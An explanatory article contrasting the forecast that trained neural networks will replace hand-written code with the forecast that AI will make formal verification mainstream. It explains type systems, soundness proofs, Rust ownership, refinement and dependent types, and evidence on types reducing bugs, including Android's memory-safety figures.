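# Will software become more predictable or more probabilistic? Type systems, proof and machine learning

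## What predictable and probabilistic mean for software

For about seventy years, people wrote nearly all software by hand, as instructions in a programming language, and a patient reader could in principle work out from the text what a program would do. A second kind of software has since spread alongside it. Developers train a mathematical function on examples until its outputs are good enough, then run it inside a product that, for example, translates text or steers a car. Nobody wrote the rules such a function follows, so developers learn how it behaves mostly by measuring it.

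There are two opposing forecasts for software. One is that trained functions will take over more and more of what programs do. The other is that mathematical proof, for decades a specialist pursuit, will become an ordinary part of programming.

### The two forecasts

The first forecast comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who also directed AI at Tesla. In a 2017 essay, he called programs that people write by hand "Software 1.0" and neural networks "Software 2.0". A neural network is a function made of many simple multiplications and additions, and training sets the numbers in those multiplications, called weights. *The Third Restructuring of Software Form* (2026) summarizes the idea as a move from "program-specified behavior" to "data-determined behavior". Karpathy explained the process again in *Verifiability*, a November 2025 blog post. The developer states an objective, such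 as the share of images that the network labels correctly. A search procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights a little at a time, in whatever direction improves the score, until the network does well.

Karpathy's main evidence was Tesla's driver-assistance system, which he described in a June 2025 talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*. He said the system began as a large body of hand-written C++ with a few neural networks that recognised images. As the networks grew, the engineers deleted the C++. For example, a network replaced the hand-written code that combined images from several cameras over time.

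The same talk added "Software 3.0", in which a developer programs a large language model by writing to it in English. In Karpathy's example, a developer who wants to classify a text as favourable or unfavourable can write rules in Python, train a network on labelled examples, or give a language model a few examples and ask it. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, reports that the slides showed a patchwork of all three kinds of software, with the newest "eating" the older two. By April 2026 the forecast had become bolder. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which a language model drafted and he looked over, described installing software by pasting a paragraph of instructions into an AI agent. He called this kind of program "less precise, but more adaptive" than an installation script. In the conversation it summarises, he imagined computers in which neural networks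 do most of the computing and deterministic tools survive as a "historical appendage". He offered this as an extrapolation and gave no date.

The second forecast is about formal verification, which means using a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise statement of what it should do. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction*, a December blog post, that AI will bring this method into the mainstream, and gave three reasons. First, writing proofs has required rare expertise and much labour, so for most systems the bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, and users bear much of the cost of bugs anyway. Language models are becoming good at writing proofs, which could reverse that calculation. Second, AI now produces source code faster than people can comfortably review it, and Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its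 code correct than have a person read it. Third, the precision of proof offsets the imprecision of language models. A model may produce nonsense, but a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift to stating correctly what the program should do. He gives no date for the change beyond "the foreseeable future", so failing to come true by a particular date would not refute either forecast.

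Both men use the word "verify" but mean different things by it. Karpathy holds that Software 1.0 automates what people can specify and Software 2.0 what they can verify. He calls a task verifiable if an automatic process can score each attempt, attempts take few resources, and the system can start afresh each time. A network that succeeds in 98 per cent of scored attempts is a success in this sense, though nobody has proved anything about it. Where no automatic score exists, training has less feedback to learn from. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* recounts how the programmer Tim Bray read an AI-written biography of himself and found subtle errors that only he could have noticed. Both senses of "verify" apply to writing proofs, because a proof checker scores attempts automatically and with little computation. That makes it the sort of task that Karpathy expects AI to master early.

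### Source code, specifications, types, proofs and learned models

Source code is a set of instructions in a programming language, whether a person or a machine wrote it. For example, the source code of a program that sorts a list of numbers might contain instructions to start with an empty result, take the numbers one at a time, and insert each into its proper place in the result.

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must achieve, not how, and is separate from the program itself. For sorting, the output must be in ascending order and contain exactly the numbers in the input, including repeats. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would meet the specification, because an empty list is never out of order. A proof that the program met this incomplete specification would be valid but worthless. Kleppmann raises this danger when he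 asks how anyone knows that the proved properties are the ones they cared about.

A type specifies what kind of value an expression can have and what a program may do with it. The sorting program takes a list of whole numbers and returns a list of whole numbers. A type checker reads the source code without running it and rejects a program that passes the sorter a customer's name. If the checker is sound, any program it accepts is free of the errors it is designed to exclude. It would still accept a "sorter" that only reverses the list, because the result is also a list of whole numbers. A simple type like this is a partial specification that a machine can check with little computation.

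Testing the sorter on a million lists leaves infinitely many lists untried, but a proof covers them all. The result starts empty, and an empty list is in order. Inserting a number into its proper place in an ordered list leaves the list in order, so the final result is in order however many numbers went in. Each insertion also adds one number from the input and loses none, which proves the other half of the specification.

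A learned model is also software in the broad sense: a function whose behaviour depends on weights learned in training. *Wasted large language models* (2026) explains that training produces low-level instructions for multiplying and adding numbers in a specific way, which a computer can execute but no person can read as code. Someone could print every weight in a network that classifies film reviews and still be unable to explain why it classified a sarcastic review as favourable.

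A further difficulty arises even before training, because nobody has a precise statement of what makes a review favourable. Developers have examples that people labelled, and the network has to generalise from those. The lack of a precise specification is usually the reason for using a learned model, since a hand-written program will often do where a short and complete specification exists. The tasks best suited to learning therefore tend to be the ones with the least complete specifications to prove a program against.

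### Deterministic and predictable

A system is deterministic if the same input and starting state always produce the same output. It is predictable if someone can say correctly, before running it, what it will or will not do. Discussions of AI and software often treat the two words as synonyms, but the software blogger vrypan uses weather and casinos to show the difference. Weather follows deterministic laws, yet forecasters can predict it only a limited way ahead. A casino cannot predict the next spin of the wheel, but it can predict its takings over many spins quite well.

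The sorting program above is deterministic because the same list always gives the same result, and predictable because anyone who knows the specification can state that result in advance.

A neural network with fixed weights and no random choices in its operation is also deterministic, provided the hardware does the arithmetic in the same order each time. If it is given the same photograph twice, it returns the same label. Switching off randomness therefore helps engineers reproduce a fault, but they generally still have to run the network to find out how it will label a new photograph.

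Randomised quicksort is the reverse case. This sorting method picks one number from the list at random, divides the others into those smaller and those larger, and repeats the procedure on each part. Two runs on the same list will usually make different comparisons in a different order, but the output is always the correctly sorted list. The number of comparisons is also predictable. For 1,000 different numbers in any starting order, the method makes about 11,000 comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of roughly 640, while the worst possible run would take 499,500. A version that always picks the first number hits that worst case when the list is already sorted, so picking at random makes the program's running time easier to predict.

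The fourth case is an agent, a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The model assigns probabilities to continuations of a text, and the system usually draws one at random. Each action changes what the model reads next, so a small early difference can lead two runs of the same task to take different actions. Such an agent is both random and hard to predict. An observer may know from many trials that it usually completes a task but still be unable to predict which files it will change in the next run.

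Predictability always concerns a particular property. With quicksort, one can predict the output but not the sequence of comparisons. Predictability also depends on the system the program runs on. vrypan points out that ordinary programs run on layers of hardware, drivers and libraries that no single developer fully understands, so a deterministic program can surprise its author.

### Two kinds of guarantee

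The difference between the forecasts becomes sharper in the guarantees that each kind of software can offer. Let f be a program and f(x) its output for the input x. The guarantee that formal verification aims at has this form:

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x))

The formula means that for every input x that meets the precondition P, the output meets the postcondition Q. For the sorting program, P requires x to be a finite list of whole numbers, and Q requires the output to be in order and contain the same numbers as x. If there is even one such list that the program would sort incorrectly, the formula is false, even if nobody ever runs the program on that list.

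For a learned model the usual guarantee is statistical:

Pr[Q(x, f(x))] ≥ 1 − ε, for x drawn from D

If x is drawn at random from the distribution D, the output meets the postcondition with probability at least 1 − ε. D describes which inputs occur and how often, and ε (epsilon) is the highest failure rate the guarantee allows. Developers estimate ε by testing the model on examples from D. If ε is 0.001, a service that handles a million requests drawn from D each day could average up to a thousand failures a day.

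The second formula does not specify where the failures occur. They may be scattered harmlessly, or they may all fall on one group of users. The formula also depends on D. Someone who searches for an input that breaks the model is not drawing at random from the distribution that the developers tested, so a small ε offers no protection against that person. The first formula covers every input that meets P, including hostile ones. Its guarantee can still fall short if P or Q is badly chosen, or if the hardware and software beneath the program do not behave as the proof assumes.

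Probability has two sources in these examples. Quicksort makes random draws whose odds the designer knows, so its average of 11,000 comparisons holds for every list of 1,000 different numbers. The film-review classifier makes no random draws, and its probability comes from the reviews it receives, whose distribution nobody knows exactly. An agent has both sources, because it makes random draws and also receives inputs whose distribution isn't known exactly.

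A statistical guarantee may not be a step down for engineering. In *Building Castles in the Air, but With Surprise Physics*, Breunig relays an online commenter's point that most engineers work with probabilistic parts all the time. A sheet of metal is one millimetre thick give or take a twentieth, production lines allow for workers' mistakes, and designers add safety margins. On this view software was the exception, and its developers were spoiled by decades of parts that did exactly the same thing each time. The argument has force, but the comparison is imperfect because a metal supplier's tolerances stay much the same between orders. With language models, Breunig observes, developers must discover the pattern of errors afresh for each application and each model.

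### AI as author and AI as running component

Machine learning enters software in two ways. A model can write source code, which people then run like any other program, or it can run inside the finished product, so that its outputs are part of what the product does. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (De La Cruz, 2026), a study of public statements and published research, finds that language models are used both in products and in the workflow that builds them, and that the resulting software is a hybrid of deterministic code and probabilistic behaviour.

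The labels people use blur this distinction. In Karpathy's Software 3.0, the language model carries out the instructions itself when the software is used. *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* (2026) uses the same name for having language models write deterministic code, and argues that this happened instead of weights replacing code wholesale. Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, similarly objects that operating-system kernels, browsers, games and most business logic still run the old way, and that the real change is in who writes them. He gives no count, and Karpathy's account of Tesla is a single case, from a field (recognising what cameras see) where nobody could write the specification.

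The forecasts need not conflict when AI writes the code. An AI may produce different source code each time it receives the same request, but once written, the code is a fixed text. A type checker or a proof checker checks it exactly as it would check a person's code, and a valid proof covers every permitted input, however erratic the process that produced it. vrypan argues that a customer who asks for a sorting program cannot foresee what code a human developer or an AI will write, and cares only whether the finished program always sorts.

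Karpathy describes a fault in MenuGen, a web application he built that takes a photograph of a restaurant menu and produces pictures of the dishes. The coding agent wrote code that matched payments to accounts by email address, although customers may pay with one address and log in with another. A specification that required every payment to reach the account of the customer who made it would have exposed the fault, because no valid proof could exist for that code, but somebody would first have had to think of the requirement and write it down.

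The conflict begins when the model becomes the running component. Karpathy later saw that an image model could do MenuGen's job if given the photograph and asked for the same menu back with the dishes drawn onto it. This makes most of the application's source code unnecessary. A developer could have specified the code that passed data between the steps and proved it correct, but no one can write a postcondition for a good picture of a stew. Developers can measure how well the model performs, but that gives a guarantee of the second kind at best, unless someone can state and prove a narrower property of the model.

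Karpathy's forecast, in its strong form, would therefore mean that Kleppmann's method applies to a smaller share of software behaviour, even if all the remaining source code came with proofs. But if proofs become easy to produce, developers will have a new reason to have a model write a program for a job instead of doing the job directly, wherever the job can be specified.

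## How a type system rules out errors before a program runs

A type checker gives a guarantee that holds for every input to a program, without running the program. It can do this because it ignores most of what the program computes and works only with the kind of value each part produces. The Technical University of Cluj-Napoca's *Types and Programing Languages* (2020) quotes the computer scientist Benjamin Pierce's definition of a type system as a "tractable syntactic method" for proving that a program lacks certain behaviours. "Syntactic" means that the method works on the program's text, and "tractable" means that a computer can carry it out in reasonable time.

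### Checking an expression step by step

The basic statement in a type system is the typing judgment:

Γ ⊢ e : τ

It means that the expression e has type τ under the assumptions in Γ, as course notes from the University of Washington explain. Γ (gamma) is the context, a list of the variables in use and their types. Each form of expression has its own rule. For a variable, the checker looks up the type in Γ. For a function f applied to an argument a, the rule is:

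from Γ ⊢ f : σ → τ and Γ ⊢ a : σ, conclude Γ ⊢ f a : τ

Here σ → τ is the type of a function that takes a value of type σ and returns one of type τ. For an if-expression the rule is:

from Γ ⊢ c : Bool, Γ ⊢ a : τ and Γ ⊢ b : τ, conclude Γ ⊢ if c then a else b : τ

Bool is the type of the truth values true and false. Both branches of a conditional must have the same type, because the type checker does not work out which one will run.

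Suppose Γ contains a list of whole numbers, xs : List, and a customer's name, name : String. It also contains two functions. The function short : List → Bool reports whether a list has fewer than two items, and sort : List → List is the sorting program. The checker handles the expression "if short xs then xs else sort xs" in four steps:

1. Γ gives short the type List → Bool and xs the type List, so by the application rule "short xs" has type Bool.
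2. Γ gives the first branch, xs, the type List.
3. By the application rule again, "sort xs" has type List.
4. The condition is a Bool and both branches are Lists, so by the if-rule the whole expression has type List.

Changing the last word gives "if short xs then xs else sort name". Steps 1 and 2 succeed as before. In step 3, the application rule requires name to be a List, but its type in Γ is String. No other rule covers applications, so the checker rejects the program. A tester who tried the program only on one-item lists would have missed the error, because the faulty branch never runs on those lists.

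One more rule explains how a finite check can cover infinitely many inputs. To check a function definition, the checker adds the parameter to the context with its declared type and checks the body once. Software Foundations' *The Simply Typed Lambda-Calculus*, a chapter of an online textbook whose proofs a computer checks, writes the rule roughly like this:

from Γ, x : σ ⊢ e : τ, conclude Γ ⊢ (λx:σ. e) : σ → τ

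The expression λx:σ. e is a function with body e and a parameter x of type σ. The checker uses only the type of x when it checks the body, so its conclusion holds for every value of that type.

### Progress and preservation

These rules would be of little use if a program could pass them and still apply sort to a name. Language designers rule this out by proving a theorem about the whole language. They first describe running a program as a series of small steps, written e → e′, that each simplify an expression. For example, "if true then a else b" becomes a. A value, such as a number or true, is a finished result. An expression is stuck if it is not a value and no step applies to it. Software Foundations' *Type Systems* gives the example of asking for the number after true.

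The theorem has two parts:

Progress: if ⊢ e : τ, then e is a value or there is an e′ such that e → e′.

Preservation: if ⊢ e : τ and e → e′, then ⊢ e′ : τ.

Progress and preservation together show that a well-typed program never gets stuck. Both use an empty context because a complete program has no undefined variables. By progress, a well-typed program is either finished or able to take a step. If it takes one, preservation guarantees that the result is also well typed, so the same argument applies after every step. Progress alone would not be enough, because a program that can take a step may still get stuck later. Software Foundations gives the example of a program meant to compute the number after "if true then true else true", which can take one step and then gets stuck.

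The proofs go through the typing rules one at a time. For "if c then a else b", the if-rule requires c to have type Bool and each branch to have the type of the whole expression. To prove progress, suppose first that c can take a step. Then the whole expression can too. If c is already a value, the expression can step to one of the branches, because c must be true or false. Software Foundations' *Properties of STLC* shows that Bool has no other values. When the expression steps to a branch, preservation holds because that branch has the same type as the whole expression.

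Soundness as a theorem about programming languages goes back to Milner's *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (1978), which summed it up as well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". Milner's proof assigned a mathematical meaning to every program. Wright and Felleisen's *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness* (1994) instead used reasoning about steps of execution, which extends more easily to languages with changeable memory and exceptions.

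"Go wrong" has a narrow meaning here. Milner gives the examples of adding an integer to a truth value, or applying an integer to an argument as if it were a function. A well-typed program never does such things, so a compiler can leave type labels out of the running program, which makes it faster. But a well-typed program may still run forever, or return a reversed list when the user wanted a sorted one. It may also divide by zero, because most languages define that as an exception that stops the program in an orderly way, which the theorem permits. The theorem is also about a mathematical model of the language. Wright and Felleisen proved it for the core of Standard ML, and a faulty compiler could still turn a well-typed program into a bad one.

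### Why a sound checker must reject some harmless programs

Consider a program of two lines:

```
search()
sort("Smith")
```

The second line is a type error, but it does harm only if the program reaches it. Suppose search() looks through the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture and stops only if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program runs forever and never reaches the error. A checker would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether this program is harmless. Course notes from the Technical University of Denmark use a similar pair of lines in which the second launches nuclear weapons.

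The example can be extended to prove that no checker can always finish and accept exactly those programs that never commit a type error. If such a checker existed, we could replace search() on the first line with any program p that contains no type error of its own. The checker would accept the two lines if p runs forever and reject them if p eventually stops, so we could use it to find out whether any such p stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this in general, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. Any real checker must accept some faulty programs, reject some harmless ones, or sometimes fail to finish, so one that is sound and always finishes must reject some harmless programs.

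The same limit applies beyond type errors. Henry Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no procedure can decide any property of what programs do when they run, except properties that all programs have or that none have. Automated reasoning about software therefore generally has to approximate, as *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024) notes. The limit remains even if the programmer writes down the claim to check. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved a version of Rice's theorem that covers tools which only check assertions supplied to them.

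Type checkers can always finish because "well typed" is a property of the program's text, but this means they can reject a program that would run correctly. "If false then 0 else true" always produces true, yet the if-rule rejects it because its branches have different types. Milner's own system also rejected programs that people might want, such as a function that takes another function f and a pair (a, b) and returns (f(a), f(b)). A programmer might use it to reverse a list of numbers and a list of names together, but the system required a and b to have the same type. Milner admitted that it rejected useful expressions and said he was unclear how burdensome it was to do without them.

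Much of the later work on types is an attempt to accept more of these programs or to exclude more kinds of error. More expressive types generally require the programmer to do more work.

### From simple types to missing values

Simple types cost the least. In older languages the programmer had to declare the type of every variable, and a function that reversed lists of numbers could not reverse lists of names. Milner removed most of both burdens. His checker works out the types from how a program uses its variables, and gives general functions general types. For example, the function map applies a given function to every item in a list, and its type is

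(α → β) × List α → List β

The letters α and β stand for any types, and the symbol × means that map takes a pair of arguments. The checker works out which types the letters stand for each time the programmer uses map, so the same definition can turn a list of words into a list of their lengths and a list of numbers into a list of their square roots. The programmer writes no types, though the error messages can be hard to follow when inference fails.

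Simple types leave many errors from missing values undetected. In many languages a variable that should refer to a customer may instead hold null, a marker for "nothing here", and its type is the same in both cases. Tony Hoare added null to the language ALGOL W in 1965 because, he later said, it was so easy to implement. He came to call it his "billion dollar mistake". *Error Handling* (Tardieu and Zacchiroli, 2023) quotes his guess that the resulting errors and crashes had probably cost a billion dollars over forty years.

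An option type gives a possibly missing value a type of its own. *Option*, from the documentation of the programming language Rust, shows a division function that returns an Option\<i32\>, where i32 is a type of whole numbers. Dividing 10 by 2 gives Some(5), and dividing 10 by 0 gives None. A caller cannot add 1 to the result, because an Option\<i32\> is not an i32. The caller first has to write what happens in each case. This takes an extra line or two wherever the type allows a missing value, even if the programmer is sure the value is present. Rust also lets a programmer unwrap the value without handling None, but the program then stops with an error if the value is missing.

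### Ownership in Rust

Types can also track when a program may use a piece of memory. In languages such as C, a program can release memory and later read it through an old reference. This is a use-after-free error, and the program may then read whatever happens to occupy that memory. Brown University's *References and Borrowing*, a teaching version of the Rust manual, works through one such error:

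```
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let num = &v[2];
v.push(4);
println!("Third element is {}", *num);
```

The first line creates a list v that can change and stores its three numbers in a block of memory with room for three. The second line makes num a reference to the third number, so num holds the number's location, not the number itself. The third line adds a fourth number, which doesn't fit, so the program obtains a larger block, copies the numbers across and releases the old block. The reference num still points into the old block, so the last line reads memory that the program has released.

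Rust prevents this by never letting a program change data while another reference to the data is in use. Each piece of data has one owner, and a reference borrows the data from it. Brown University describes the compiler's check in terms of permissions to read, write and own data, where owning includes the right to release it. At first v has all three permissions. When num borrows from v in the second line, v loses the permissions to write and own until the program last uses num, in the fourth line. But push in the third line needs permission to write, so the compiler rejects the program, reporting that it cannot borrow v as mutable because it is also borrowed as immutable. If the programmer swaps the last two lines, the program compiles, because v regains its permissions before the call to push.

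The compiler does this without any information about how lists grow. Rust's *Lifetimes* says that the compiler checks only whether the program gets access to change the data while a reference to it must remain valid. If v had spare room, push would leave the numbers where they were and num would still point to the right place, but the compiler would reject that program too. The same guide says that Rust rejects several entirely correct programs "because lifetimes are too dumb".

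Programmers have to learn to organise programs around ownership, and sometimes have to write annotations. For example, a function might return a reference either to the first string in a list or to a default string. The compiler does not infer which input the result points to, so the programmer has to state it in the function's type. According to Rust's guide to ownership, a C compiler would accept a dangerous version of such code on the assumption that it is correct, whereas a Rust programmer has to show that all references are valid before the code will compile.

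### Refinement and dependent types

None of the types so far can express that a number is small enough. An array of ten items has positions 0 to 9, and asking for position 10 is an error that simple types miss, since 10 is a whole number like any other. A refinement type adds a condition to an ordinary type. The function that fetches an item from an array can have this type:

get : (a : Array) → {i : Int | 0 ≤ i < length a} → Item

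The part in braces is the type of whole numbers i that are at least 0 and less than the length of a. Suppose a program contains "if 0 ≤ i and i < length a then get a i else none". In the first branch, the checker has to prove that 0 ≤ i < length a, which follows directly from the condition it can assume there. If the programmer wrote i ≤ length a by mistake, the proof would fail at i = length a, and the checker would reject the program. Systems such as Liquid Haskell, an extension of the language Haskell, pass these small proofs to an automatic solver.

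With refinement types, the programmer has to write the conditions and sometimes help the solver prove them. Suppose a program stores a picture as one long array and finds a pixel at position row × width + column. This position is always in range if the row and column are, but proving it means reasoning about the product of two unknown numbers, and no algorithm can decide every such statement about whole numbers. Refinement type systems therefore usually restrict conditions to simpler arithmetic. In cases like the pixel position, the programmer can supply an extra fact or add a check that runs with the program. Rejections also become harder to predict, because they depend on what the solver can prove, whereas most programmers can learn to predict what a simple type checker will reject.

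With dependent types, the type itself can contain values that the program computes. Let Vec n be the type of lists of length n. A function that joins two lists can then have the type

append : Vec n → Vec m → Vec (n + m)

Its definition has two cases, where [ ] is the empty list and x :: xs is the list xs with x added at the front:

append [ ] ys = ys

append (x :: xs) ys = x :: append xs ys

In the first case n is 0, so the result must have length 0 + m, which is m, the length of ys. In the second case n is k + 1, where k is the length of xs. The inner call returns a list of length k + m, and adding x makes it (k + m) + 1, which equals (k + 1) + m as required. If the programmer forgot the "x ::" and dropped an item, the length would be k + m and the checker would reject the definition, so no test would be needed to find the mistake.

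A small change, such as declaring the length of the result as m + n, makes this harder. The first case then requires m + 0 to equal m. It does, but a checker that computes sums by counting down the first number cannot simplify m + 0 until it has a value for m. The programmer has to prove the equation separately and tell the checker where to use it. Large programs with dependent types need many small proofs like this one.

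### Types as propositions

If f has type σ → τ and a has type σ, then f a, the result of applying f to a, has type τ. If we drop f and a and read the arrow as "implies", this rule becomes one of the oldest in logic, that "τ" follows from "σ implies τ" and "σ". This is an instance of the Curry–Howard correspondence, which matches every type with a proposition and every program of that type with a proof of it. A function from σ to τ is a proof that σ implies τ, because it turns any proof of σ into a proof of τ. A pair of values, one of type σ and one of type τ, proves "σ and τ". A dependent function, which for each x returns a value of type τ(x), proves that τ(x) holds for all x.

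A type can therefore be a complete specification. The sorting program can have the type

sort : (xs : List) → {ys : List | ys is in order and has the same items as xs}

In a dependently typed language, the function returns the list ys together with a proof of the condition. Its type expresses the "for all x" formula for formal verification. The program that only reverses its input type-checked as List → List, but it cannot have this type because no proof exists that its output always meets the condition.

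A checker can work within the limit set by Rice's theorem because the programmer supplies the proof and the checker only has to examine it. The correspondence also requires programs to terminate. A function defined by f(x) = f(x) never returns anything, so a simple checker could give it any type, and it would then "prove" every proposition. Languages for writing proofs therefore reject definitions that they cannot show to terminate, which rules out additional harmless programs. *Pure Subtype Systems Are Type-Safe* (2024) notes that some general-purpose languages keep a separate part for proofs, in which everything terminates and the correspondence holds.

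### Ways out of the type system

Many popular languages give up soundness on purpose. TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, has published design goals that list a sound type system among the things its developers are not trying to build. They aim for a balance between correctness and productivity. With the usual settings its checker accepts this program:

```
const xs: number[] = [];
const x: number = xs[0];
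x.toFixed();
```

The checker labels x a number, but the list is empty, so x holds JavaScript's "undefined" and the last line crashes. Preservation fails at the second line. A sound alternative would give xs[0] an option type, and programmers would have to handle a missing value each time they read from a list.

Dart, a language from Google, began with the same policy. Its designers wanted to catch bugs without burdening programmers with false warnings, according to Mezzetti, Møller and Strocco in *Type Unsoundness in Practice*. Dart now has a sound type system, which relies partly on checks at run time.

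TypeScript also has a type called "any". The checker allows every operation on a value of type any and accepts it wherever another type is expected, so a customer's name labelled any can go into the sorter unchecked. This lets a team add types to an old JavaScript program one file at a time, an approach called gradual typing. But values computed from an any value are often of type any too, so the unchecked part of the program grows.

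Researchers have designed gradually typed languages that enforce types by testing values as they pass from unchecked to checked code. If a value fails the test, the program stops at the boundary and reports that value. In Reticulated Python, a research variant of Python, these tests made programs up to six times slower as programmers added types. TypeScript deletes its types before the program runs and performs no such tests.

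Rust confines the exception to marked places. Inside a block labelled "unsafe", a programmer may use raw pointers, whose validity the compiler does not check. Programmers need such blocks to communicate with hardware and to build basic components, including the growing list in the example above. Someone must verify by other means that each unsafe block follows the rules the rest of the program depends on, and reviewers can find the blocks by searching for the word. A mistake in one can corrupt memory that a well-typed part of the program reads much later, so the soundness of ordinary Rust code depends on the unsafe code it uses.

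### Types that reason about chance

The guarantees so far have concerned what a program will never do. Types can also establish facts about probabilities, as Reed and Pierce showed in *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (2010). Their subject was differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about a single member. A program M adds random noise to its answers. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

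Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here ε measures privacy loss, not the failure rate it stood for earlier. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing one patient's record can raise the probability of any answer by at most about 10.5 per cent.

The amount of noise a program needs depends on its sensitivity, which is how far its answer can move when one record changes. A count of patients with diabetes changes by at most 1, so it has sensitivity 1. In Reed and Pierce's system, the type of a function includes its sensitivity, and the typing rules calculate it. If one function has sensitivity 2 and passes its result to another with sensitivity 3, the combination has sensitivity 6. If a program uses its input twice, the sensitivities of the two uses add up.

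The system treats adding noise as a function with its own sensitivity. The function takes a number and returns a probability distribution. The distance between two distributions is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities they give to the same outcome. With suitable noise, changing the number by 1 moves the distribution by at most ε. A count has sensitivity 1, so a noisy count has sensitivity 1 × ε. A function from databases to distributions with sensitivity ε is exactly an ε-differentially private program. If an analyst publishes two noisy counts, each with ε = 0.1, the checker adds them to get 0.2 for the whole program, which means the probability of any outcome can change by a factor of at most about 1.22. If the analyst had promised 0.1, the checker would reject the program.

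The result holds for every pair of neighbouring databases, and the checker reaches it without running the program or sampling its answers. Formal and probabilistic methods are therefore not strict opposites, since a proof for all inputs can establish a bound on a probability. As with randomised quicksort, this works because the designer knows the odds of the random draws. In practice, a computer only approximates the noise that the theorem assumes. The type does not show whether the published count is accurate enough to be useful. It would not help with the film-review classifier either, because nobody can write down the distribution of its inputs for a checker to use.

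## What type checking has changed in practice

A soundness proof shows that well-typed programs are free of certain errors. Its practical value depends on how often programmers would have made those errors and how many testing would have caught anyway. Evidence of this value is weak for software as a whole but strong for one class of error, the misuse of memory.

### Old bugs and comparisons between languages

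In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) tested whether type checkers would have caught a sample of 400 bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects on GitHub. For each bug, they restored the code as it stood just before the fix, added type annotations by hand, and ran two checkers, TypeScript and Facebook's Flow. Each checker would have caught about 15 per cent of the bugs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 11.5 to 18.5 per cent. The bugs that neither caught included misread specifications and wrong pieces of text.

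The figure probably understates how much types help in daily work, because the sample left out mistakes that programmers fixed before sharing their code. But the researchers knew where each bug was when they added the annotations, and a working programmer would not.

Ray and colleagues (2014), in *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub*, compared the number of bug fixes across 729 projects in 17 languages. They counted a change as a bug fix if its description contained words such as "bug" or "fix", and they allowed for each project's size, age and number of developers. Eleven languages differed significantly from the average number of fixes, and statically typed and functional languages had modestly fewer.

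*On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (Berger and colleagues, 2019) repeated the analysis, and most of these differences disappeared. The original study had identified languages by file extension, and many of the ".ts" files it counted as TypeScript contained translations of on-screen text. The new team also read a sample of the supposed bug fixes and found that about a third were something else. After the team corrected for these problems and for the number of comparisons, only four languages still differed significantly, and the differences were tiny. The original team disputed parts of the reanalysis.

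Neither result shows that types have no effect. People choose different languages for different work, and counting fixes is a crude way to measure defects, so a method like this could easily miss a 15 per cent reduction in bugs.

### Memory errors in Android

Android contains a great deal of C and C++, which allow a program to read or overwrite memory it should not touch. In recent years Google has written more and more of its new low-level Android code in Rust, whose ownership rules prevent such errors in ordinary code. Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). In November 2025 Google's Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that they made up less than 20 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Their share had been above 70 per cent in 2019.

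Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. Vulnerabilities are most common in recent code, because people find and fix the ones in old code over time. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) estimates that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Suppose a system contains 400 undiscovered memory vulnerabilities and people fix a quarter of them each year. If new C++ code adds 100 a year, the total stays at 400. If the new code is in Rust instead and adds none, the total falls to 300 after one year and to about 127 after four.

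Android had roughly 5 million lines of Rust by late 2025, and Vander Stoep reports one potential memory vulnerability in them, which Google fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. An estimate based on one case is uncertain, but even the top of its 95 per cent confidence interval, about 1.1 per million, is some 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate.

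Other differences between the two bodies of code may explain part of the gap. Attackers and researchers have spent much longer looking for flaws in the C and C++ code, and Google's developers chose which components to write in Rust. But such differences seem unlikely to add up to a factor of several hundred. Google's productivity figures call for more caution. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions and spent 25 per cent less time in review. Developers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Many of the same people wrote both languages, but nobody assigned the tasks at random.

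Types provide only part of this safety. Rust also checks positions in arrays while the program runs, and stops the program if one is out of range. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust is in unsafe blocks. The one near-miss was in an image library called CrabbyAVIF. It was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its block of memory. Android's memory allocator had placed forbidden regions next to the block, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently corrupting other data.

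### Does AI coding spread typed languages?

Anders Hejlsberg, the lead architect of TypeScript, argues that types are especially useful when AI writes the code. *GitHubで人気の言語ランキング「PythonがTypeScriptに抜かれた」ことの意味* (平田, 2026) describes an interview in which he told GitHub that an AI converting half a million lines of code may make things up, but types give people and AI tools a reliable way to check the result. Idan Gazit, who leads GitHub's research group, says in the company's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development* (2025) that AI is starting to change which languages developers choose.

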